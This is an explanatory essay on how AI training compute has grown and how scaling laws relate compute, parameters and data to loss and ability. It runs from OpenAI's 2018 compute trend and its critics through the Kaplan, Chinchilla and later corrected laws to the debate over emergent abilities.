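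The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week that people had built knowledge into the winning programs as well. Human designers, for example, gave AlexNet's type of network a structure that lets it recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. This is true, but Sutton's claim can still hold, because that structure is very general knowledge and the network still has to learn what a dog looks like. Sutton's choice of cases is a more awkward problem. Hanson had complained in 1998 that Moravec's evidence came from vision, speech and chess, fields where processor speed plainly mattered, and Sutton's list is nearly the same. In 2019 it was still reasonable to wonder whether language and general knowledge would follow the pattern.

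Sutton attributed the pattern to the falling cost of computation. But by the time he wrote, the amount of compute used by the largest AI projects was growing much faster than falling costs could explain.

### OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase

In *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then researchers at OpenAI, estimated the training compute of 15 prominent AI systems. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. Doubling every two years would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period. The original text gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, which is the figure recorded in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) and used by early critics.

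Developers rarely published their training compute, so Amodei and Hernandez worked it out in one of two ways. They could count the arithmetic. AlexNet made 90 passes through 1.2 million images, with about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps for each image. Each step is two operations, and training takes about three times as much work as simply running the network:

$$1.2 \times 10^6 \times 90 \times 0.75 \times 10^9 \times 2 \times 3 \approx 5 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

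Or they could start from the hardware. Two cards at 1.58 trillion FLOP per second, running for five and a half days (475,000 seconds) and doing useful work a third of the time, give

$$2 \times 1.58 \times 10^{12} \times 475{,}000 \times 0.33 \approx 5 \times 10^{17} \text{ FLOP}$$

The two results agree closely, and OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three, which is more than accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold rise. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that DeepMind trained to play Go entirely through games against itself, was at the top of the range, at nearly 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

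In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the series back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The booms and busts in AI funding barely showed up in the data. OpenAI also listed important results that had used little compute, including *Attention Is All You Need*. That 2017 paper introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. Training it took only about 16 times as much compute as training AlexNet, and about a 20,000th as much as training AlphaGo Zero.

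At one doubling every 3.4 months, the 300,000-fold rise took a little over five years. According to AI Impacts' figures at the time, the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the data used. At those rates, a dollar bought between 3 and 19 times as much computing by the end of that period. Developers must have supplied the remaining factor of roughly 16,000 to 110,000 by using more hardware for longer. Measured in orders of magnitude, better chips account for between 8 and 24 percent of the rise.

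A rough check from the hardware gives a similar answer. AlexNet trained for five and a half days on about $1,000 of equipment. OpenAI believed that the largest runs of 2018 used equipment worth several million dollars, and AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. If its equipment was worth $5 million, AlphaGo Zero used 5,000 times as much hardware by value for seven times as long. Together these account for a factor of about 36,000, which leaves a factor of 8 for better chips.

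Developers needed both money and ways to use many chips at once. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results in OpenAI's series used one to eight graphics chips. Between 2014 and 2016, the large ones used 10 to 100, and adding more brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found ways to process much larger batches of examples and to have many copies of a program generate training data in parallel, as AlphaGo Zero did with its games. Google also built its own AI chips, called TPUs.

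### Why critics expected the trend to end

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long spending could sustain the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold a year, while its price was falling far more slowly, so the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including preliminary runs. A technology company could spend perhaps $20 billion at most on one experiment, roughly the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, and the trend would reach that limit in 3.5 to 4.5 years. The US government might spend $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, the same share it had spent on the Manhattan Project, and the trend would reach that limit in 5 to 6 years. If a new kind of chip made computing a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend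 could continue for another 3 or 4 years.

By the same arithmetic, a single training run would cost $1 trillion in 2024 or 2025. OpenAI had pointed out that this was the world's annual spending on computer hardware. (Carey's footnotes mistakenly treat 0.97 years per tenfold increase as 0.97 tenfold increases per year. Correcting this makes all these dates up to half a year earlier.) Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to last another five years on proven hardware. Carey called this bold, since by then no private company could have kept up with the trend.

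Carey thought the trend mattered even if it would be short-lived. Even 3.5 more years would take the largest experiment past about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years at a middling estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. With a learning method as efficient as the brain's, that might be enough to produce the intellect of an adult. Developers did reach that amount of compute, or very nearly, but it took them seven years.

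Garfinkel (2018), in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. OpenAI had presented its trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. But AI's progress since 2012 was already visible, so if it had taken far more compute than people realised, each increase in compute had produced less progress than they thought. An observer who had assumed a sevenfold rise and then learned of a 300,000-fold one should conclude that each order of magnitude had produced less than a sixth of the progress they had assumed. Such rapid growth in compute would also be harder to sustain. Garfinkel therefore expected progress to slow fairly soon, at a disappointing level.

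Garfinkel noted that this is the normal way to read such figures in most fields. When drug companies spend exponentially more on research but discover new drugs at the same rate, nobody expects a surge in new drugs. He allowed for one exception. If there were some threshold of compute, perhaps the brain's, beyond which AI would become far more capable, faster growth in compute would bring that moment closer. But he thought it very hard to make a convincing case for such a threshold.

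Garfinkel was right that growth in training compute would slow, but progress did not disappoint. His argument relied on the risky assumption that compute would yield about as much progress in future as it had in the past. AlphaGo Zero, which used the most compute of any system in OpenAI's trend, could only play Go. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with only about 1.5 times as much compute, could translate, summarise, answer questions and write simple code. Most of the difference came from what the developers had used the compute for.

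### What happened after 2018

OpenAI's trend ended around the time OpenAI published it. Between 2017 and 2020, the largest training run grew by that factor of 1.5, while the trend implied a factor of about a thousand. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates for 123 milestone systems going back to 1952 and refitted the trend. The table compares its results with OpenAI's and gives Epoch AI's current figure for language models in the last row.

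| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010 | All milestone systems | 21.3 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2012 to 2018 | The 15 systems in OpenAI's analysis | 3.4 months | 12-fold |
| 2010 to 2022 | Milestone systems, without the very largest | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Late 2015 to 2022 | The very largest systems | 9.9 months | 2.3-fold |
| Since 2020 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

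OpenAI's calculation was correct. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted only the systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017, their own larger dataset gave a doubling time of 3.7 months. But DeepMind had used far more compute on its Go programs than anyone else was using on anything, and those programs came at the very end of OpenAI's series, where a few extreme points can change the slope of the whole line. Sevilla and colleagues explain the difference by treating the largest projects as a separate group, whose compute started at 10 to 100 times that of other systems with DeepMind's first AlphaGo in late 2015 and then grew more slowly. They acknowledge that they chose the group's members by intuition and justified the choice afterwards. The group has only 16 systems, so its 9.9-month doubling time is uncertain and the slower growth may be noise.

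In 2022, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, was still extrapolating from the older 3.4-month figure in its own *AI and Compute*. According to Sevilla and colleagues, the center concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made that rate unsustainable, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

By 2025, training compute was far below OpenAI's trend. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If OpenAI's trend had continued from AlphaGo Zero to that month, the largest run would have used around 50,000 times as much compute. Between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4, compute doubled about every eight months. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on all its cloud computing in 2025, far less than the trillion-dollar training run would have cost.

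The extrapolation was wrong about the growth in spending. The field could go quickly from $1,000 of equipment to several million dollars' worth, but only once, because AlexNet's budget had been trivial and rich companies already owned plenty of chips. After that, a run ten times larger needed a budget ten times larger, which someone had to approve. Carey and Garfinkel both anticipated this. But growth in training compute did not slow to the pace of Moore's law, as it might have if research budgets had stayed at their 2018 level, because AI companies found paying customers and investors. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded in 2021, spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, and by the third quarter of 2026 its annualized spending was about 90 times as much.

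### Whether the growth can last to 2030

Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth, with a 90 percent interval of four- to sixfold, and says the trends behind it "appear set to continue through 2030". The recent data are weak, however, because leading companies have mostly stopped publishing the details needed to estimate their training compute. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI acknowledges that it has little data on these companies' models after early 2025. The largest known training run was a year old in mid-2026, but this may be only because nobody outside the companies could measure the newer ones.

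Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the length of leading runs had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer who starts later can overtake one who is still training. If the trend continues, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with an estimated range of 2025 to 2029. Growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers made up the difference, which they could do by buying even more chips.

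The supply of text is harder to judge. In a widely quoted estimate, summarised by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI calculates that there are about 300 trillion tokens of good public text (a token is a word or part of one) and that developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. If developers enlarge the model and the training text in equal proportion, fivefold annual growth in compute requires 2.2 times as much text each year. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. At that rate, training sets would grow from there to 300 trillion tokens in less than three years. Running out of text need not stop compute from growing, because developers can reuse the same text several times, have models write new text, or put the compute into reinforcement learning, but the extra compute would then be less comparable to the compute behind the earlier trend.

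The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may be slowing further, but Epoch AI does not find the evidence for this statistically significant, and it may only reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips. Leading developers' computing power has grown faster because they have taken a larger share of the total. OpenAI's data centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, which, together with better chips, roughly quadrupled its computing power each year. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had only 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025.

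That leaves them room to outgrow the world's supply for only a few years. If the two companies have 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, their share grows by a third each year and reaches 80 percent within five years. From then on they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep that supply growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks is possible only if AI itself dramatically speeds up the economy. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's remark that the trends appear set to last through 2030.

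Developers also have to divide their chips between training models and running them for customers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for running AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to run them, and the price of renting a graphics chip had risen by about 30 percent that year. Computing was getting more expensive for developers who rent, although the field's early forecasts had started from its falling price.

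Electricity and construction have not yet held back the largest sites. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that power capacity doubles every ten months. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) extrapolated from past growth that the leading machine in 2030 would have two million chips, hardware costing $200 billion and a power demand of 9 gigawatts. The largest sites in late 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt. If their power capacity kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 9 gigawatts in 2029.

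Sites of this size take about two years to build, so construction plans give some warning of what comes next, and they point to slower growth. The largest site Epoch AI knew of in November 2026, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had the computing power of 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The largest site it lists through January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with the equivalent of 3.7 million. That is a 2.5-fold increase in 14 months, while doubling every seven months would give a fourfold increase. However, the list covers less than half of the world's AI compute, so it could be missing a larger site, and developers can also spread a training run over several sites.

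Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle own much of the hardware. Epoch AI found that their capital spending was growing by 70 percent a year, while the cash from their operations was growing by 23 percent. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026, and the companies would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep increasing it. The cash Amazon had left after investment had already fallen to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026). The Information, reporting on a panel of cloud-computing executives, described capital as the main bottleneck. It cited an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. At that rate, a 9-gigawatt site would cost up to $450 billion.

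Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) takes the opposite view, based on how Anthropic has financed its expansion. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, Anthropic announced $50 billion of investment in data centres and chips. By August 2026 Epoch AI had traced nearly that much debt behind the project. Investors had committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 percent interest.

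This is good evidence that lenders will back a fast-growing AI company well beyond its current income, but weaker evidence that they could do so at ten times the scale. Most of the money depended on a promise from Broadcom or Google, and if current trends continue, capital spending by Google's parent, Alphabet, will exceed its operating cash flow in early 2027.

Analysts expect spending to level off. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows it rising from $777 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2027, then staying at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. Such forecasts deserve some scepticism, since analysts raised their figure for 2026 from about $485 billion to $730 billion between January and July of that year. If spending does level off, compute growth will slow sharply, because the capacity that companies buy each year will grow only as fast as chips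 improve, which is about 1.5-fold a year.

If training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest training run of 2030 would use 125 times as much compute as the largest of 2027. If it grew only 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips have recently, developers would reach that level in 2032. At 1.5-fold a year, they would reach it in about 2039.

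## 2017 to 2022: measured laws linking compute to prediction error

A hundredfold increase in training compute matters to a forecast only if it makes models better, and until about 2017 researchers could rarely predict how much better. They did know that more data helped. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) pointed out that researchers were still developing and comparing language programs on a million words of text or less, although hundreds of billions were available online. Banko and Brill trained programs on up to a billion words to choose between commonly confused words, such as "then" and "than", and the programs kept improving as the amount of text grew.

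In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Baidu turned this kind of observation into a measurement. They tested neural networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For each task, they cut the training data into nested portions, each about twice as large as the last, and searched for the model size that did best on each portion. The experiments used computing time equivalent to about 50 years on a single graphics chip.

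In all four areas, error followed a power law. If *m* is the number of training examples, then

$$\text{error} = a \times m^{-b}$$

so multiplying the data by some factor always divides the error by the same amount. On a graph with logarithmic scales this is a straight line, and the exponent *b* is its steepness. Learning theory had mostly predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1, but Hestness and colleagues usually found values between 0.07 and 0.35. The difference is enormous in practice. With the exponent they measured for naming the object in a picture (0.31), halving the error takes about nine times as many pictures. With their exponent for predicting the next word (0.066), it takes about 39,000 times as much text.

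Better network designs lowered the line without making it steeper. Two different kinds of language model had nearly identical exponents, although later researchers found design changes that alter the exponent. Hestness and colleagues also expected every line to flatten eventually because some error is irreducible. For example, nobody can always guess the next word. They saw this flattening only in toy problems. They suggested that, for real tasks, a developer could extend the line to estimate how much data and computing a given accuracy would require.

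### Kaplan's three power laws

OpenAI did this for language models on a much larger scale. Dario Amodei, who had worked on one of the speech systems that the Baidu team tested, guided the project. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained transformers on text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They varied the number of parameters, the amount of text, the length of training, the network's shape and the number of examples it processed at once.

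The loss they measured is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 5 percent. When only one of parameters, data and compute was in short supply, the loss followed a power law in that quantity:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

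Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *C* is the training compute when allocated optimally between model size and amount of text. The constants *N_c*, *D_c* and *C_c* depend on details such as how text is split into tokens.

| Quantity | Range covered | Exponent | Fall in loss from doubling it | Fall in loss from ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 768 to 1.5 billion | 0.076 | 5% | 16% |
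| Training tokens | 22 million to 23 billion | 0.095 | 6% | 20% |
| Training compute | Eight orders of magnitude | 0.050 | 3% | 11% |

The 11 percent in the last row comes from 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, which is 0.89. Ten times the compute would lower a loss of 3 to 2.67, raising the typical probability of the right token from 5 to 7 percent. Halving the loss would take 20 doublings of compute, or about a million times as much. Returns diminish steeply, but within the range tested they diminished at a constant rate, and forecasters need that regularity to extrapolate.

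The laws also held fairly well across different network shapes and kinds of text. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the web pages but fell in parallel.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) also estimated how best to spend a growing compute budget, *C*. The best number of parameters grew as *C* to the power 0.73 and the amount of text only as *C* to the power 0.27, so most of the added compute should go into larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times as large on about twice as much text.

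Kaplan and colleagues noticed that this advice led to a contradiction. If the amount of training text grows that slowly, the loss can fall with compute at an exponent of only about 0.03 under the data law, but the compute law predicts an exponent of 0.05. At some point the compute law therefore predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and expected their laws to fail there or earlier. That was far more compute than any model in their experiments had used, but GPT-3, which OpenAI announced four months later, used more than a third of it.

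The researchers had no theory of why the laws held, so they had no good way to tell when to trust them. They also left open whether a lower loss would make models better at useful tasks.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis

OpenAI trained GPT-3 only to predict text. The model had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested what GPT-3 could do after seeing a few examples of a task in its prompt, with no further training. It was sometimes competitive with systems trained specifically for the task, though it struggled with some tests.

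According to Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, many researchers saw GPT-3 as a colossal waste of compute for moderate gains in test scores. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) drew the opposite conclusion. He had expected the curves to start bending before 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3's loss was about where an extension of Kaplan's line would have put it. The model had also become able to learn from examples, though nobody had designed it to do so.

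Gwern used this to revive an old idea, which he called the scaling hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, intelligence comes from simple neural networks and simple learning rules applied to varied enough experience at a large enough scale, so the main thing missing for AGI was scale. He noted that this fitted Moravec's timetable, in which the necessary computing would become cheap enough in the 2020s.

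As a forecast, the argument needs three premises:

1. The curve continues. More compute and data keep lowering the loss at roughly the measured rate.
2. Lower loss brings general ability. A model that predicts text well enough can reason, plan and learn new tasks.
3. The necessary compute is affordable. Someone will pay for a model good enough to matter before the diminishing returns make it too expensive.

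The curve fit supported only the claim that loss would keep falling as compute grew, up to some limit. GPT-3 was an impressive test of this claim because OpenAI had trained it with far more compute than any model Kaplan had fitted. But a power law with no floor predicts that loss will approach zero, which is impossible for natural language, so the curve had to flatten at some point.

Gwern made a good case that developers could afford much larger models. He estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million and that models with trillions of parameters would cost $10 million to $100 million. He argued that even a hundredfold scale-up of GPT-3 would cost at most about 1 percent of what the Manhattan Project did. Developers later went further, and the largest training run known by mid-2026 used about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute. But nobody knew what loss AGI would require, so nobody could calculate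 its price. Under Kaplan's law, a hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 21 percent, and the law can't be used to tell whether that is enough for AGI.

Gwern linked loss to general ability by arguing that memorising is only initially the easiest way to predict text. A network can store thousands of sums in the space it would need for a general method of adding. But a large part of the internet contains far more sums than the network can store, so with enough text the easiest way to predict them all is to learn to add. Other skills should follow the same pattern. This mechanism is plausible, but it does not determine which skills appear at which loss, and Gwern himself asked how anyone could predict which skills would emerge when.

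The blogger nostalgebraist rejected this link in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He accepted that people would build wonderful things with larger models, but expected the models to be no smarter than GPT-3 or even GPT-2 in any important way. He thought they would get better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning, but that little would come of it. His prediction was badly wrong about what language models could eventually do. It is harder to say how wrong it was about pretraining alone, because the models that reason best were also trained with reinforcement learning, which Kaplan's curves do not describe.

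### Chinchilla: smaller models and more text

For two years, developers followed Kaplan's advice and built ever larger models. Most of the largest, from GPT-3 to the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG, learned from about 300 billion tokens or fewer. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, showed that this wasted compute. The team, at DeepMind, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best division of compute in three ways, one of which was to fit a formula to the loss:

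$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*E* is the irreducible loss, which even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable. The next term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the last is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text.

Training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and token, so *C* ≈ 6*ND*. With a fixed budget, a larger model therefore has to make do with less text. The loss is lowest where a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much as the lost text would cost, which happens when

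$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Combining this with the budget gives

$$N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \qquad D \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If α and β are about equal, both powers are about one half. The three methods gave powers of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for parameters, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should therefore use about three times as many parameters and three times as much text. At the scale of the largest models of the time, this meant training on about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 was trained on fewer than 2.

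Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind compared Chinchilla with Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model trained with about the same compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 percent correctly and Gopher 60.0 percent. Chinchilla also did better on 58 of 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests. Chinchilla's MMLU score in March 2022 was already higher than forecasters had expected for June 2023. The year before, 73 experienced forecasters had predicted on average that the best score would be 57.1 percent in June 2022 and 63.4 percent in June 2023.

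The comparison is strong evidence because DeepMind made the prediction before training the model, which used about 200 times the compute of the largest runs in one of the three analyses. However, it covers only one pair of models. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grew more slowly at high compute, so even models sized by their rule might be too large.

Growing model size and text at the same rate also nearly removes the contradiction between Kaplan's laws. If text grows as the square root of compute, then under the law for data the loss can fall with an exponent of 0.095 × 0.5, or 0.0475, almost the same as the 0.05 in the law for compute. The predicted breakdown near GPT-3's scale came mostly from giving the models too little text.

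The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterward. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so developers who expect many users have good reason to train them on far more tokens per parameter. In 2024, Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

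### Why Kaplan's allocation was wrong

For Chinchilla's compute budget, Kaplan's rule calls for a model of 500 to 800 billion parameters, depending on how many examples the model processes at once. Chinchilla has 70 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the error to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers usually lower this rate gradually during training, and Kaplan's team had used the same long schedule for every run. Two studies published in 2024 found that the choice of schedule made little difference.

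*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) traced most of the error to how Kaplan's team counted parameters. The team had left out the embedding, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers, because excluding it gave tidier curves. The embedding is a negligible share of a large model's parameters but can be most of a small model's.

Pearce and Song fitted a relationship between the two counts that shows how this distorts the slope. A model with 100,000 parameters by Kaplan's count has about 2.3 million in total, and one with 10 million has about 20 million. Going from the smaller model to the larger, Kaplan's count rises 100-fold while the total rises only about 9-fold. If text also grows 9-fold, as the Chinchilla rule requires, compute by Kaplan's count rises about 900-fold. Model size then seems to grow as compute to the power 0.68, although the true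 power is 0.5.

Pearce and Song simulated Chinchilla's formula over Kaplan's range of model sizes, counting parameters as Kaplan had, and got powers of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and analysed the same runs both ways. They got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embedding parameters.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) instead reproduced Kaplan's experiment and corrected it one step at a time, using more than 900 training runs. After each correction, the best model size grew as a power of compute, and the table gives that exponent for one of the paper's two datasets.

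| Setup | Power for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fit the fall in learning rate to each run | 0.57 |
| Instead keep the learning rate constant after warm-up, and tune the training settings for each model size | 0.50 |

The final layer turns a model's internal calculations into a probability for every possible next token, and leaving it out underestimated the compute of the smallest models by about 90 percent. The warm-up is a period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan's lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model, which was as long as some small models should have trained in total. Those models needed extra text just to get through it, so larger models seemed to need hardly any more text than small ones. (Kaplan's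 own raw figure was 0.88. His team had noticed that their batches of examples were too large for small models, and an adjustment for this brought it down to 0.73.)

All these mistakes affected small models most, so they changed the slope of the line that forecasters then extended to large models. The original graphs showed little sign of a problem, because the points lay close to a straight line. When Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's setup, a power law still explained more than 99 percent of the variation in model size.

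### Refitting Chinchilla

The Chinchilla formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) fitted the same formula to 240 training runs and found different constants. They could not get DeepMind's original data, so they recovered the runs from a published graph by reading the position and colour of each dot.

| Constant | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
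|---|---|---|
| *E*, the irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| *A* | 406 | 482 |
| *B* | 411 | 2,085 |
| α, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β, for text | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale | About 70 | About 20 |

DeepMind's fitting program had stopped before it found the best values. The DeepMind team confirmed that this happened because they had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers too small for the program to continue. The same fault made their results look far too precise. They had reported that the exponent for model size lay between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range this narrow would need about 600,000 training runs, whereas DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

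The correction supports the equal-growth rule, because all three of DeepMind's methods now agree on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. It matters more for extrapolating the loss. Chinchilla's predicted loss is 0.23 above the irreducible level with the original constants and 0.16 above it with the new ones, which leaves about a third less room for improvement.

Including an irreducible loss also changes how much extra compute is predicted to help. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute reduces the part of the loss above *E* by 34 percent. For a model like Chinchilla, with a predicted loss of about 1.97, that lowers the total to about 1.92, a drop of less than 3 percent, whereas Kaplan's law predicts a drop of 11 percent. The two formulas are compatible over Kaplan's range, where the reducible part was much larger, but diverge when extended beyond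 it. When Pearce and Song fitted Kaplan's type of curve to data simulated from Chinchilla's formula, they got a compute exponent of 0.07, close to the 0.06 that Kaplan had found before adjusting for batch size.

Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) combines Chinchilla's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. When fitted to a restricted set of training runs and used to predict results far beyond them, its formula had about a sixth of the error of Chinchilla's. With a fuller set of runs, the two formulas were about equally accurate.

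### From loss to ability

The corrected formula gives some idea of how loss relates to ability, because it can estimate the losses of Gopher and Chinchilla from their sizes and training data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Total | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

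The two totals differ by only 1.3 percent, yet Chinchilla did much better on the exam, so small differences in loss can evidently matter a great deal. Most tokens are either easy or impossible to predict, and knowledge and reasoning affect only some of the rest, so a large gain on those tokens can barely change the average.

The gain was also uneven. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including college mathematics and formal logic, and on four BIG-bench tasks, including mathematical induction and logical arguments. Some of these tests are small, so chance may explain part of the difference, but lower loss seems to have helped less with formal reasoning than with knowledge.

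Wei, Tay and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities cannot be forecast from smaller models. They called an ability emergent if it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and they listed 137 examples. One was modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. Models trained with less than about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, but above that, accuracy rose quickly. This was encouraging for the scaling hypothesis, because more compute might bring abilities that no existing model had. But nobody could predict when an ability would arrive by extrapolating from scores at the level of chance.

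Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* As *Emergence* (2025) quotes them, they argued that emergent abilities appear "due to the researcher's choice of metric". Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the entire answer right with probability *p*¹⁰:

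| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The left column can improve steadily while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test exaggerates this pattern, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the improvement tends to look smooth if researchers give partial credit, for example by counting how many tokens they would have to change to correct the answer.

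This explains many of the reported jumps, but strict scoring is often the right choice. A program with one wrong token may not run, so the ability does arrive suddenly for the person who needs it. Schaeffer and colleagues give forecasters a way to anticipate this, by extrapolating the smooth measure and calculating when the strict score will rise. That works only if the smooth measure is predictable for the task.

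*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models even on continuous measures. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a sensible standard for such claims: a jump is more convincing if it still appears after changes to the metric, the prompt and the mix of easy and hard questions.

Forecasters began extrapolating benchmark scores soon after GPT-3. Kaplan's laws predict loss, not test scores, so *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) used the results of the eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues had tested. Later researchers found it more promising to predict scores from loss. Models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar scores, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text, and several studies found that scores followed a simple curve as loss fell.

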